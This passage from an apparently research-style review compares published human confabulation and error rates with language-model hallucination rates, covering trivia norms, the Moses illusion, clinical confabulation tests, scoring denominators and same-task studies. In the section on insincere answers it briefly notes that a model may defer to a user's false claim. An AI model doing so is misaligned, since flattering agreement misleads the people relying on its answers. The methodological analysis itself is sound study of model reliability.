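Across questions, the correlation between average confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.93. People were more confident on questions that more people could answer, but this correlation does not show that each person could pick out their own mistakes. Participants were fairly confident in some of their wrong answers. The 23% rate of wrong answers per question includes wrong answers at any level of confidence, so it is best treated as an upper limit on confabulation in the strict sense. To estimate the strict rate, a researcher could count only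 wrong answers above some level of confidence, such as 50%, and apply the same rule to the model.

Response times in Coane and Umanath's study give some evidence that the errors were not careless. Wrong answers took an average of 18.4 seconds and right ones 17.8 seconds, while "don't know" took only 11.4. People typing the first thing that came to mind would probably have been faster. "Don't remember" took 18.1 seconds, which is consistent with people searching their memory and giving up. "Don't know" often reflects a quick judgment that there is nothing to search for.

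### How difficulty, format and date change the rate

Coane and Umanath sorted their questions into four groups by difficulty, with average accuracy of 3%, 18%, 40% and 70%. People gave about as many wrong answers in the hardest group as in the next one, but far fewer right answers, so a much larger share of their answers to the hardest questions must have been wrong. If people answered 25% of the questions in each of these two groups wrongly, for example, 89% of their answers in the hardest group would be wrong, compared with 58% in the next. People decline to answer more often as questions get harder, but not often enough to keep their answers reliable.

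The format of the question matters too. Coane and Umanath gave the same questions to other older adults as a multiple-choice test with four options and no way to decline. Accuracy rose from 33% to 59%, but the share of wrong answers doubled to 41%. Many of these were unlucky guesses, but the higher accuracy suggests that some people who say "don't know" have partial knowledge. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option* describes the same trade-off in tests of knowledge about autism, where offering "don't know" reduces random guessing but can hide partial knowledge.

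Online participants may look up answers, in which case the test is no longer closed-book for them. Wertgen and Richter's online participants got 41% of the questions right, compared with 31% in the laboratory. Looking up answers may explain some of this gap, but the two groups may also have differed in knowledge. Coane and Umanath asked online participants not to use the internet and expected few to do so, since workers on the platform are paid by the job and searching takes time.

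Excluding participants can also make human results look better than they are. Duñabeitia and colleagues tested 317 people but removed 23, mostly because they got fewer than 20% of the answers right, which the researchers took as a sign of inattention. Some of the 23 may have been paying attention but known very little. If so, a fair comparison with models would have to include them, because nobody drops a model from a leaderboard for scoring badly.

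Norms also go out of date. In 1980, 87% of students could name Tonto as the Lone Ranger's sidekick and only 7% knew that Baghdad was the capital of Iraq. By 2012, few knew Tonto and many more knew Baghdad. For 62 of the oldest and hardest questions, average accuracy was 12% among students in 1980, 2% among students in 2012 and 24% among older adults in Coane and Umanath's sample. A model trained on text from many decades does not match any single generation, so whether it appears to know more than people can depend on the age group used for comparison.

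### Questions that take something false for granted

Many people answer "two" to the question about Moses and the ark, an effect psychologists now call the Moses illusion. The question comes from a 1981 study by Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson, who had told participants that some questions might contain a mistake and that they should point it out, so the errors did not come from politeness. Few people are fooled if the question names Nixon instead of Moses, because the false name has to resemble the true one in meaning. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures.

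The best-supported explanation is that people compare a question with their memory only roughly. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit tested this in 1991 by having people study the correct facts just before the questions. People still missed many of the distortions in the questions, so not knowing the facts or failing to retrieve them did not explain the errors. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz (2008) found that people noticed the distortion more often when the question was in a hard-to-read typeface, perhaps because they read it more carefully.

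People who answer "two" to the Moses question usually know enough to reject it, whereas nobody in Bishop's survey could have known anything about the Public Affairs Act. The Moses illusion is therefore a failure to check rather than a false memory, and it should have its own category in a baseline. Kim and colleagues' category of semantic illusions serves the same purpose for models.

The original question is no use for testing a model, because it has been discussed so often that the model may have learned both the trick and the answer. New questions of the same kind are easy to write, such as "What did Alexander Graham Bell use as the filament in his first successful light bulb?" The test also needs undistorted questions, or a respondent could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The signal detection formulas apply here too. If someone objects to 70% of the distorted questions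 and 10% of the undistorted ones, d′ is 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.81 and c is 0.38, so this person is fairly good at spotting false premises but reluctant to object.

The designer must also find out who had the relevant knowledge, by asking who invented the light bulb in a separate question. Asking people this first gives them a hint, but asking it afterwards risks a wrong answer caused by the distorted question. Hannah Bottoms, Andrea Eslick and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2010 that people who had failed to notice a false premise were more likely to repeat the false detail on a later test. One solution is to ask the knowledge questions several days earlier, among many others, so that nobody connects them with the trick. With a model, the designer can ask each question in a new conversation.

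## How often patients and healthy controls confabulate in clinical tests

Clinicians also give people quizzes in which the right answer to some questions is "I don't know." Most people who take these tests have a brain injury or disease, and researchers often chose them because they confabulate. The studies are still useful for a human baseline, mainly because in many of them healthy people answered the same questions.

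### Who confabulates, and when

Confabulation is classically associated with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man in a London hospital in the early 2000s. He said that it was 1976, that he was 42 and that Richard Nixon was US president. He also said that his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week.

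Confabulation can also follow a head injury, a brain infection or bleeding from a ruptured aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). Some people with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia confabulate too. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) call the disorder "rather infrequent" in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*.

Most of these false memories sound ordinary. In the studies Dalla Barba and La Corte review, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic. When a doctor asked one 67-year-old woman how her illness had begun, she said that she'd had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother had called the doctor. Only someone who knew her age could tell that this was false.

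In 1987 Kopelman distinguished provoked confabulations, false memories given in reply to a question, from spontaneous ones, which patients offer unprompted. According to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry*, he noted that patients' provoked errors on memory tests resembled those healthy people make after a long delay. He therefore saw provoked confabulation as a normal response to a weak memory. Making similar kinds of errors doesn't mean that patients and healthy people make them equally often. But the similarity suggests that a healthy person's rate depends on how much they have forgotten, so a baseline for recall of an event has to state the delay.

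Because it is hard to prove that nothing prompted a statement, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, classified patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they acted on their false memories. One woman packed her suitcase and told a nurse that she had to look after her little boy, although all her children were adults. She produced no false words on a word-list test, while another patient produced 37 but never confabulated in conversation. Schnider and colleagues conclude that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders. Dalla Barba and La Corte object that some confabulations fit neither category.

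Quizzes and benchmarks with fixed questions mostly measure provoked confabulation, so a low error rate on them would not rule out unprompted false statements.

### What the clinical tests score

Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 areas. The questions cover the patient's past and plans, the current date and place, the meanings of words, and public events. Two areas contain questions that a healthy person should be unable to answer, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did, or what the patient did on 13 March 1985. "I don't know" counts as correct for these questions.

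Raters mark each reply as correct, an error, "I don't know" or a confabulation. In *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (2017), Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues set numerical limits only for questions about time. Getting the year wrong by up to five years counts as an error, and anything further off counts as a confabulation. On other questions, a minor distortion is an error and a major discrepancy is a confabulation. The researchers concede that this boundary is arbitrary. Four independent raters agreed on every answer, but another team could set the boundary elsewhere and get a different rate.

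The Battery's scoring is narrower than the broad definition of confabulation. If a healthy person says it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday, the answer is wrong but doesn't count as a confabulation. A person can therefore have a low confabulation score and still make many errors.

Cooper and colleagues' Provoked Confabulation Test has the same purpose as the Battery. It is easy to confuse with the Dalla Barba Provoked Confabulation Interview, a shorter test related to the Battery whose Spanish version has 60 questions.

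The California Verbal Learning Test is a general memory test that also records false recall. The patient hears a list of 16 words five times, tries to recall it after each reading, and tries again after hearing a second list and after a longer delay. An intrusion is any word the patient recalls that was not on the list. Counting intrusions takes little judgment, but the total, like the number of false details per witness, is not a rate.

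Carers use the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List (NVCL-20) to rate what they have observed, including spontaneous confabulation. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho et al., 2023) reports that these ratings are related to scores on the Battery and the Provoked Confabulation Test. *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools* (Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies, 2018) reports that agreement between raters was good to excellent overall, but only moderate for provoked confabulation in Korsakoff patients. The raters also knew the patients' diagnoses, which may have led them to expect confabulation. Like the intrusion count, the list cannot give an error rate, because nobody records how many true statements the patient made.

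Question tests can miss confabulation that is obvious at home. In *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2020) gave the Battery to two people with Alzheimer's disease. A woman who had described journeys she never made confabulated on only five of the 165 questions. A man who was certain that his sister was stealing from his house answered all 165 correctly.

### Patients and healthy people side by side

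Schnider and colleagues also asked 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a watercove?", mixed with 15 about real things. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues gave a similar questionnaire and the California test to another group of patients with amnesia, or severe memory loss. The table compares these results with those from the Battery. Each percentage is the reported number of confabulations or answers divided by the number of questions.

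| Test and study | Patients | Patients' result | Healthy people | Healthy people's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation Battery, Dalla Barba and colleagues | 13 severe confabulators | 22%, then 18% a year later | 13 | "Sporadic", no figure |
| Invented things, Schnider and colleagues | 5 spontaneous confabulators | 21% | 12 | 5% |
| Invented things, Schnider and colleagues | 10 others with amnesia | 7% | 12 | 5% |
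| Invented things, Nahum and colleagues | 25 with amnesia | 4% | None | – |
| False words recalled, Schnider and colleagues | 16 with amnesia | 15.0 per person | 100 | 1.0 per person |
| False words recalled, Nahum and colleagues | 27 with amnesia | 3.6 per person | The same 100 | 1.0 per person |

On the Battery, the 13 patients confabulated 471 times in 2,145 answers. Most of their false memories were based on something real. About 37% were habits or familiar facts that the patient mistook for a specific event, as when a retired man says he went to the office yesterday. Another 19% were true events in the wrong time or place, and 18% were confusions between events or between relatives. Only 18% were plausible memories with no recognizable source, so wholesale invention, which Gary Marcus considers rare in people, made up a minority of confabulations even among these patients.

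The average number of false words is unstable in small samples. Both groups had severe amnesia, but the first averaged four times as many false words as the second. One patient can change such an average considerably. In Schnider and colleagues' study, a single patient produced 65 of the group's 240 false words.

The questions about invented things are the most relevant to language models because they require an explanation, not just a yes or no. Between them, the 12 healthy people answered about ten of 180 questions, and none answered more than three. This 5% rate is one of the few human figures for this kind of question, but with so few people the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The questions also needed better checking, since one was "Where is Premont?" and Premont is a real town in Texas.

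Most of the patients did about as well as the healthy people. They had severe memory loss but usually admitted that they had never heard of Princess Lolita. Schnider and colleagues take this as evidence against the old theory that patients confabulate to fill any gap in memory. The five spontaneous confabulators averaged 21%, but individual results ranged from zero to eight answers, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

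Nahum and colleagues found more support for the gap-filling theory. Patients who confabulated more on Dalla Barba's questionnaire also answered more questions about invented things, with a correlation of 0.69. But that correlation depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both measures. The published scores of the other 14 patients give a correlation of only about 0.3.

### What happened when a therapist corrected every error

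Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, tested whether feedback could reduce confabulation in 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. Ten had nine treatment sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a news story or a photograph from their own life, and recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. After each attempt, the therapist pointed out every error and showed the original item again. The therapist also advised patients that "not answering is better than guessing".

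Both groups took tests without feedback before and after the three weeks, and could give up to 72 correct answers on them. The last column shows the number of confabulations divided by the sum of confabulations and correct answers.

| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer | Confabulations per 100 answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 58 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 | 16 |
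| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 | 59 |
| Waiting, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 62 |

The treated patients' confabulations fell by almost three quarters, and their correct answers nearly doubled. They also left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before, so skipping questions does not explain the drop. Koriat and Goldsmith's students, by contrast, had avoided wrong answers by skipping questions. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment too, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0.

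The patients on the waiting list confabulated more after three weeks. Triviño and colleagues suggest that they got worse with time. But these patients also left ten fewer questions unanswered and got about as many right as before, so they may just have become more willing to answer.

The researchers did not assign patients to the trial's groups at random, and the therapist knew who was in which group. They also counted guesses as confabulations, so some of the improvement could be a drop in guessing. The treatment combined corrections, a second look at the material, practice and advice against guessing, so it is unclear which of these helped. Still, the change was large enough to concern anyone building a human baseline. If people learn after each question whether they were right, their error rate may fall during the test, and a model that gets no such feedback would be at a disadvantage.

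### Why patients are the wrong baseline and their controls a better one

Patients selected for confabulation or amnesia would be a very easy baseline for a language model to beat. A study that recruits people because they confabulate will find a high rate of confabulation. During the two years of recruitment for the Granada trial, the hospital's neuropsychology service treated about 500 patients. Only 24 had lasting spontaneous confabulations, and the trial enrolled 20 of them. Nahum and colleagues selected patients for amnesia instead, but all 19 who took Dalla Barba's questionnaire still confabulated at least once.

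The samples are also few and small. In *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, Borsutzky, Fujiwara and colleagues (2008) noted that few researchers had systematically studied confabulation even in Korsakoff syndrome, where it is a classic symptom.

The Battery's subject matter is also an obstacle, because patients confabulated most on questions about events in their own lives, which have no equivalent for a model. Questions about public events would suit a model better, but the general-knowledge norms already cover those with results from hundreds of healthy people.

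Healthy controls, unlike patients, are not selected because they confabulate. The controls in Dalla Barba and colleagues' study, who matched the patients in age and education, rarely confabulated on the same 165 questions. This suggests that healthy people seldom say something seriously false about their own lives when asked plain questions, even though many of them might fail a hard quiz. To establish a baseline, researchers would have to test a larger group of healthy people and publish their ordinary wrong answers as well as their confabulations.

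The "don't know" questions are worth borrowing because they directly measure whether someone admits ignorance. Nahum and colleagues found that even their patients very rarely confabulated on these questions, though in Kopelman's comparison healthy controls also made some errors.

Many of these questions would need replacing before a model could take the test. A model's training data may include a biography that says what Marilyn Monroe's father did, and it makes no sense to ask a model how it spent a day in 1985. The Spanish interview has more suitable questions, such as what the made-up word "adikapo" means and who won the World Cup in 1977, a year without a football World Cup. For the second, a scorer should also accept the answer that there was no tournament.

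## Whether published human rates can be set beside model rates

The choice of denominator alone can determine whether people or a language model appear to confabulate more. Suppose a group of people and a model are asked the same 100 questions with known answers, and both may say "I don't know". On average, the people get 40 right and 15 wrong and abstain on 45. The model gets 80 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 8.

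| Error rate | People | Model | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per question asked | 15/100 = 15% | 12/100 = 12% | Model |
| Errors per answer given | 15/55 = 27% | 12/92 = 13% | Model |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | 15/60 = 25% | 12/20 = 60% | People |

The model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the people, so it would score higher on any quiz that deducts points for errors, however large the deduction. But Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions not answered correctly that were answered wrongly, and on that measure the model did more than twice as badly, at 60% against 25%. It admitted ignorance on 8 of the 20 questions it failed to answer correctly, while the people did so on 45 of their 60. An employer who wants few false statements should choose the model, while a researcher studying who admits ignorance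 would rate the people higher.

Even that researcher should be careful, because the model's 20 questions differ from the people's 60. Someone who has never heard of a chemist can easily say so, but a respondent who knows a lot will fail mainly on obscure questions, perhaps including many where partial knowledge makes a wrong answer seem right.

Rates with different denominators are easy to convert if a study reports the numbers of right, wrong, partial and withheld answers. The hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer, is not enough by itself, since 60% could mean 12 out of 20 or 54 out of 90. Tests that require an answer to every question cause another problem. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that on such tests the share of questions answered correctly equals the share of answers that are correct. Errors per question asked and errors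 per answer given are also equal, but the hallucination rate is 100% for anyone who makes a mistake, unless some answers are partly correct.

### How much depends on the questions

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, measured how much a fabrication rate depends on the request. They wrote 270 impossible programming requests, such as one to use a software package that does not exist, and 91 similar requests that a programmer could fulfil. They gave them all to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. In 54% of replies to the impossible requests, the models wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible, or made false claims about what the code did. They refused in 31%, and in the rest they gave a sound answer anyway, for example by correcting a misspelled name.

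Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, more than twice the 15% explained by differences between models. Thirty-three requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and ten fooled none. One request that fooled 16 models was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

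Models fabricated 94% of the time when a request named a nonexistent JavaScript package, but only 14% of the time when it misspelled the name of a real one. That 80-point gap is larger than the one between the best and worst models, which fabricated on 23% and 90% of all the impossible requests. Framing also mattered, as models fabricated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, compared with 43% of those that began "I'm learning" a language. Each request appeared in only one framing, so this 21-point difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34.

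The 34% and 15% figures would change with a different selection of requests or models, and Dasu and colleagues did not test closed models or people. But their results show that two rates can differ by tens of points only because the questions differ. No calculation can correct for this if people and models answered separate sets of questions, so both have to answer the same ones.

Choosing questions because they cause errors makes the problem worse. If people and a model each get 20% of 1,000 questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, a test that keeps only the 200 questions the model missed will give the model an error rate of 100%, while the people's rate is still 20%. Real filters are less extreme, but AA-Omniscience used models' results to keep its questions hard, which makes models look worse. Roediger and McDermott chose word lists that had already caused many false memories,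 so their results make people look worse. Designers can avoid both problems by sampling questions from a defined pool before testing anyone.

### One event and a lifetime of reading

A witness may see a robbery once, for a minute, but can choose which details to describe. A model may have seen the same fact hundreds of times in its training text, but it is tested on questions it didn't choose. Comparing a witness's low error rate with a model's score on expert questions therefore favors people. A word-list memory test favors the model if the list is in the prompt, because the model can still read it when answering. Changing the denominator of the error rates corrects neither comparison, because the tasks differ.

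General-knowledge questions are fairer, but researchers usually can't tell whether a respondent who answers wrongly forgot the fact or never learned it. In an experiment with a film or a word list, the researcher knows everything the person studied and can calculate how much of it the person remembers. Hardly anyone has such a record of a person's schooling, and few researchers have one of a model's training text.

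### Permission to decline, and a reason to

Psychologists once misread two sets of memory studies because the studies differed in whether people could decline to answer. Eyewitness researchers had found that free accounts were more accurate than answers to direct questions, while laboratory researchers had found that people did better when they chose from a list than when they recalled a word themselves. Witnesses giving free accounts could leave things out, but people choosing from a list usually had to answer every item. In experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith separately varied the answer format and whether people could skip questions. When people could skip, they were about equally accurate whether they recalled answers or chose from a list, so the accuracy of free accounts had come from the freedom to leave things out.

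The option to decline lowers people's error rates because they use it well. In Koriat and Goldsmith's later study with cash penalties, students' confidence averaged 89% for the answers they chose to give and 29% for those they withheld.

Models may use the option to decline less often, even when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still answered almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they compared each decision to answer or decline with the best choice given the model's stated confidence. With penalties of at least 10 points, GPT-5 nano made the best choice on only 19% of questions, and no model in their table exceeded 62%.

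Other results are more encouraging. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%, and abstained more often when the instructions set a higher threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. The paper attributes an earlier attempt's failure to its training algorithm and reward design. The same stated penalty can therefore change the behavior of some models but not others.

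Mentioning the option of admitting uncertainty can also make a large difference. Kim and colleagues asked two small open models closed-book questions in many wordings, with instructions that asked only for an answer. In 36% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the model neither gave the right answer nor expressed doubt in any wording. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, this share fell to 4%. The drop may exaggerate the effect on ordinary use, because a single expression of doubt in any wording removed a question from this group.

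Researchers can partly correct this confound by giving people and models the same permission to abstain and the same scoring rule, but they cannot be sure that the rule influences both equally.

### Insincere answers, length and tools

Some nonvoters say they voted because they are embarrassed, and some survey respondents answer carelessly. Their false answers raise the human rate but are not confabulations. Model rates can rise in a similar way, since a model may defer to a user's false claim or make mistakes because it was prompted to play a participant in a memory experiment. Researchers can reduce these errors by removing the reasons for them, but they can rarely identify every insincere answer afterwards.

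Longer answers contain more opportunities for error. Dando and Adam's witnesses invented only about 2% of their details. If those inventions occurred at random, about two thirds of the interviews would still fail under a rule like Harvey LAB-AA's, which fails a whole document for one invention. Measuring errors per claim corrects for length but rewards padding. An answer with one false claim out of five has an error rate of 20%, and adding 15 obvious facts reduces it to 5%.

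People also control their accuracy by choosing how precise to be (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2008). Comparing witnesses, who may answer vaguely, with models tested on a benchmark that demands exact answers therefore favors the witnesses, unless the researcher holds both to the same level of precision.

Access to tools usually improves results. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, and people who secretly look up quiz answers will also seem to know more. Researchers can correct for this by allowing both sides the same tools or none. Time is harder to equalize. Students can run out of time much as models run out of output, but no formula converts minutes of thought into words of model output. In Dasu and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M3 reached its output limit on 28 of 361 requests without producing an answer. When the researchers raised the limit eightfold, it finished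 23 of them. Counting the unfinished replies as failures had added about five points to its hallucination rate.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates what a system knows, its competence, from what it does on a particular occasion, its performance. For example, babies drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect objects to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation.

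Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer, with examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. When researchers designed misleading images to fool programs that saw through a simulated human retina, the images also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. A program may label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" because it has to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
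- Adapt the task to each. Experimenters reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate all three.

These adjustments can also confirm a difference. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim because he lacked the vocal tract for speech, and he still failed to learn its grammar.

Firestone's distinction applies well to abstention. In the example that opened this section, the people got 40 questions right, but they might have got more right by guessing on the 45 they didn't answer. Koriat and Goldsmith's students gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions when they had to answer everything. Firestone's point about rewards may also explain why Wang and colleagues' penalties had so little effect. The students could lose real winnings, whereas the models were only told about a penalty. The nearest equivalent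 for a model may be a reward during training.

Kim and colleagues' results offer weaker support for hidden competence. The models answered 62% of the questions they had gotten wrong correctly under some change of wording or settings, so they seemed to have the knowledge. But they answered a typical question in this group correctly in only about 13–17% of the rewordings. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses, and a user who asks once will usually get the wrong answer.

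For many purposes, performance matters more than competence. A false statement misleads its reader even if the model would have answered correctly had the question been worded differently. An employer should therefore measure errors under working conditions, with the tools and instructions that people and the model would have. Competence matters more for general statements, such as Hinton's claim that people confabulate just as models do.

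*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, showed that unequal preparation can distort a comparison. An earlier study had found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received only the test items. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

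On the confabulation tests, models sometimes get better preparation than people. AA-Omniscience gives models clearer advice against guessing than the quiz studies gave people, which should make people look worse. Practice can also increase errors. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted more words they had never heard after trying to recall a list than after doing arithmetic. Several examples in a prompt that end in "I don't know" might also teach a model to abstain more often. A researcher therefore has to check how each side was prepared.

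Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers examine machines' scores critically but rarely question how the human equivalent was chosen and scored. He warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of human ability. Marcus's impression that people rarely make things up wholesale may be an example. Using confabulating patients as the baseline would make the opposite mistake of understating human ability.

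### Which published measures can be compared

The table pairs each human measure with the closest test of models. No pair is comparable as published. "Comparable after correction" means the two tests measure much the same thing, and researchers could make the rates comparable by recalculating them or by giving people and models the same questions and instructions. "Not comparable" means the tasks would still differ even after these changes.

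| Human measure | Closest test of models | Verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge norms | AA-Omniscience | Comparable after correction | Different questions and advice about guessing |
| Quiz with cash penalties | Wang and colleagues' stated penalties | Comparable after correction | Different questions, and the model has no money at stake |
| Claims to recognize invented names | Jung and Gonen's questions about whether a thing exists | Comparable after correction | Different invented items and response scales |
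| Healthy people's explanations of invented things | Jung and Gonen's questions about what an invented term means | Comparable after correction | Different items, and only 12 people |
| Opinions about an invented law | Jung and Gonen's false-premise questions | Not comparable | An opinion need not state anything false |
| Moses illusion | Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions | Not comparable | People remember earlier versions of a question |
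| Witness accounts | HalluHard | Not comparable | Witnesses choose which details of one event to report, while models must cite sources |
| False recall from word lists | The same lists in a prompt | Not comparable | The model can still read the list |
| Misleading questions about a film | Planted answers to factual questions | Not comparable | People recall an event, while models draw on general knowledge |
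| Lineups, childhood events and clinical questions about a patient's life | None | Not comparable | The model has no such experiences |

General-knowledge norms and AA-Omniscience come closest to an ordinary comparison, and one partial correction is to pick people and models with similar accuracy. Wertgen and Richter's participants got 37 of every 100 questions right and 23 wrong. GPT-5 (high), in Jackson and colleagues' launch results, got 39 right and about 49 wrong, about twice as many errors. But the people who worked alone in *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall* got 65 right and 6 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got 59 right and 5 wrong on the revised AA-Omniscience, almost the same error rate. Someone could cite the first pair to show that models confabulate more than people, or the second to show that they are about equal. The people and the model answered different questions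 in both pairs.

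## What happened when people and models were given the same task

A few researchers have given people and models the same questions or documents, which removes the biggest obstacle to comparing their error rates. But they often gave one side more help or counted its mistakes differently.

### One person's answers to TruthfulQA

The human baseline for TruthfulQA comes from a single person. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the benchmark's 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because they believe a myth. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that it can help. To check their answer key, Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to answer 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and then reused those answers as the human baseline. They marked 94% of the researcher's answers as true, compared with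 58% of GPT-3's, which it gave without internet access and with the instructions that worked best.

This scoring counts "I have no comment" as true, because it asserts nothing false. Lin and colleagues also recorded which answers were informative, so a reader can calculate all three error rates by counting true but uninformative answers as abstentions.

| Error rate | One person | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
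| Errors per question asked | 6% | 42% |
| Errors per answer given | 6% | 66% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | 46% | 53% |

The person did far better on the first two measures. The two look similar on the third, but GPT-3 failed to give a correct answer to 79% of the questions, compared with only 13% for the person.

One respondent cannot show how much people vary. Even the 6% is uncertain, because some of the "false" answers may be reasonable disagreements with the key. Another outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7% of them. Lin and colleagues suspect that both researchers made some mistakes, perhaps because they lacked time.

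The choice of questions also lowered GPT-3's score, because Lin and colleagues tested some draft questions on it and dropped those it consistently got right. The effect seems modest, since GPT-3's average truth score under the default prompt was 28% on the unfiltered questions and 21% on the full set. The prompt had a larger effect, with GPT-3 giving true answers to 58% of the questions when told to be truthful, but to only 12.5% when the prompt contained examples of answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist.

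Lin and colleagues added results for several later models, including WebGPT, which could search the web. These did better, but even the best remained well below the person. A high score today would be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public since 2021 and models may have learned the answers. The version that offers two answers to choose from also has a flaw. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple program can tell the right answers from the wrong ones with 69% accuracy using only surface features such as cue words, compared with about 50% for guessing. The paper offers a cleaned set of 476 questions, but the 94% human score is not a baseline for that set, because it comes from written answers to the original questions.

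### Two studies of myths with opposite results

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 statements from a book about psychological myths, such as "We only use 10% of our brains." The models had to answer "True" or "False" and then explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. For the human comparison, they reused data from a 2024 study of 150 psychology students, and report two human acceptance rates from it, 63% and 51%.

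Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, found instead that models made more errors than people about autism. They gave 178 people in Spain and three models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) 18 false and 10 true statements, two of them repeats. One of the false statements was "Autistic people have no empathy." They report an error rate of 36% for the people and 45% for the models.

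The people in the two studies were very different. Almost 90% of the Spanish participants had a university degree, and about a fifth were close to someone with autism, so they may have known more about the subject than most people. Human results also vary when the statements stay the same. An earlier survey of 829 people on the same 50 psychological myths found a belief rate of 43%, well below both rates that Koopman and Zuccon used.

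All 50 statements on the psychology list count as false, which favors any person or model that tends to say no. The myths also come from a well-known book that debunks them, and the models' training data may have included the book or discussions of it. Some items are debatable, such as "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people," which the answer key counts as a myth.

The low rates for models also depended on the prompt. Koopman and Zuccon had each model write a passage supporting a myth, then asked about the myth again with that passage in the prompt. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini 51%, about the same as the students, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. The students read no such passages, so these higher rates are not a fair comparison either.

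In the autism study, the answer format alone could have produced the gap. People rated each statement from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counted as agreement. The researchers converted the models' answers into percentages of agreement and averaged them. Suppose a person and a model are equally unsure about a false statement. The person chooses 3, which counts as no error, while the model's answer becomes 50% agreement, or half an error.

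The published human figure of 36% is also doubtful. The study lists the share of people who agreed with each of the 18 myths, and these shares average 22%. Including the errors on the true statements raises the figure only to 24%. The average agreement with all 26 different statements, true and false, is 37%, close to the published figure. If the researchers calculated something like this, their "error rate" would rise whenever someone correctly agreed with a fact. They do not publish the models' results for each statement, so nobody can redo the comparison from the paper. The comparison is weak evidence that models agree with more myths than people do.

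### Seeing connections that the evidence does not support

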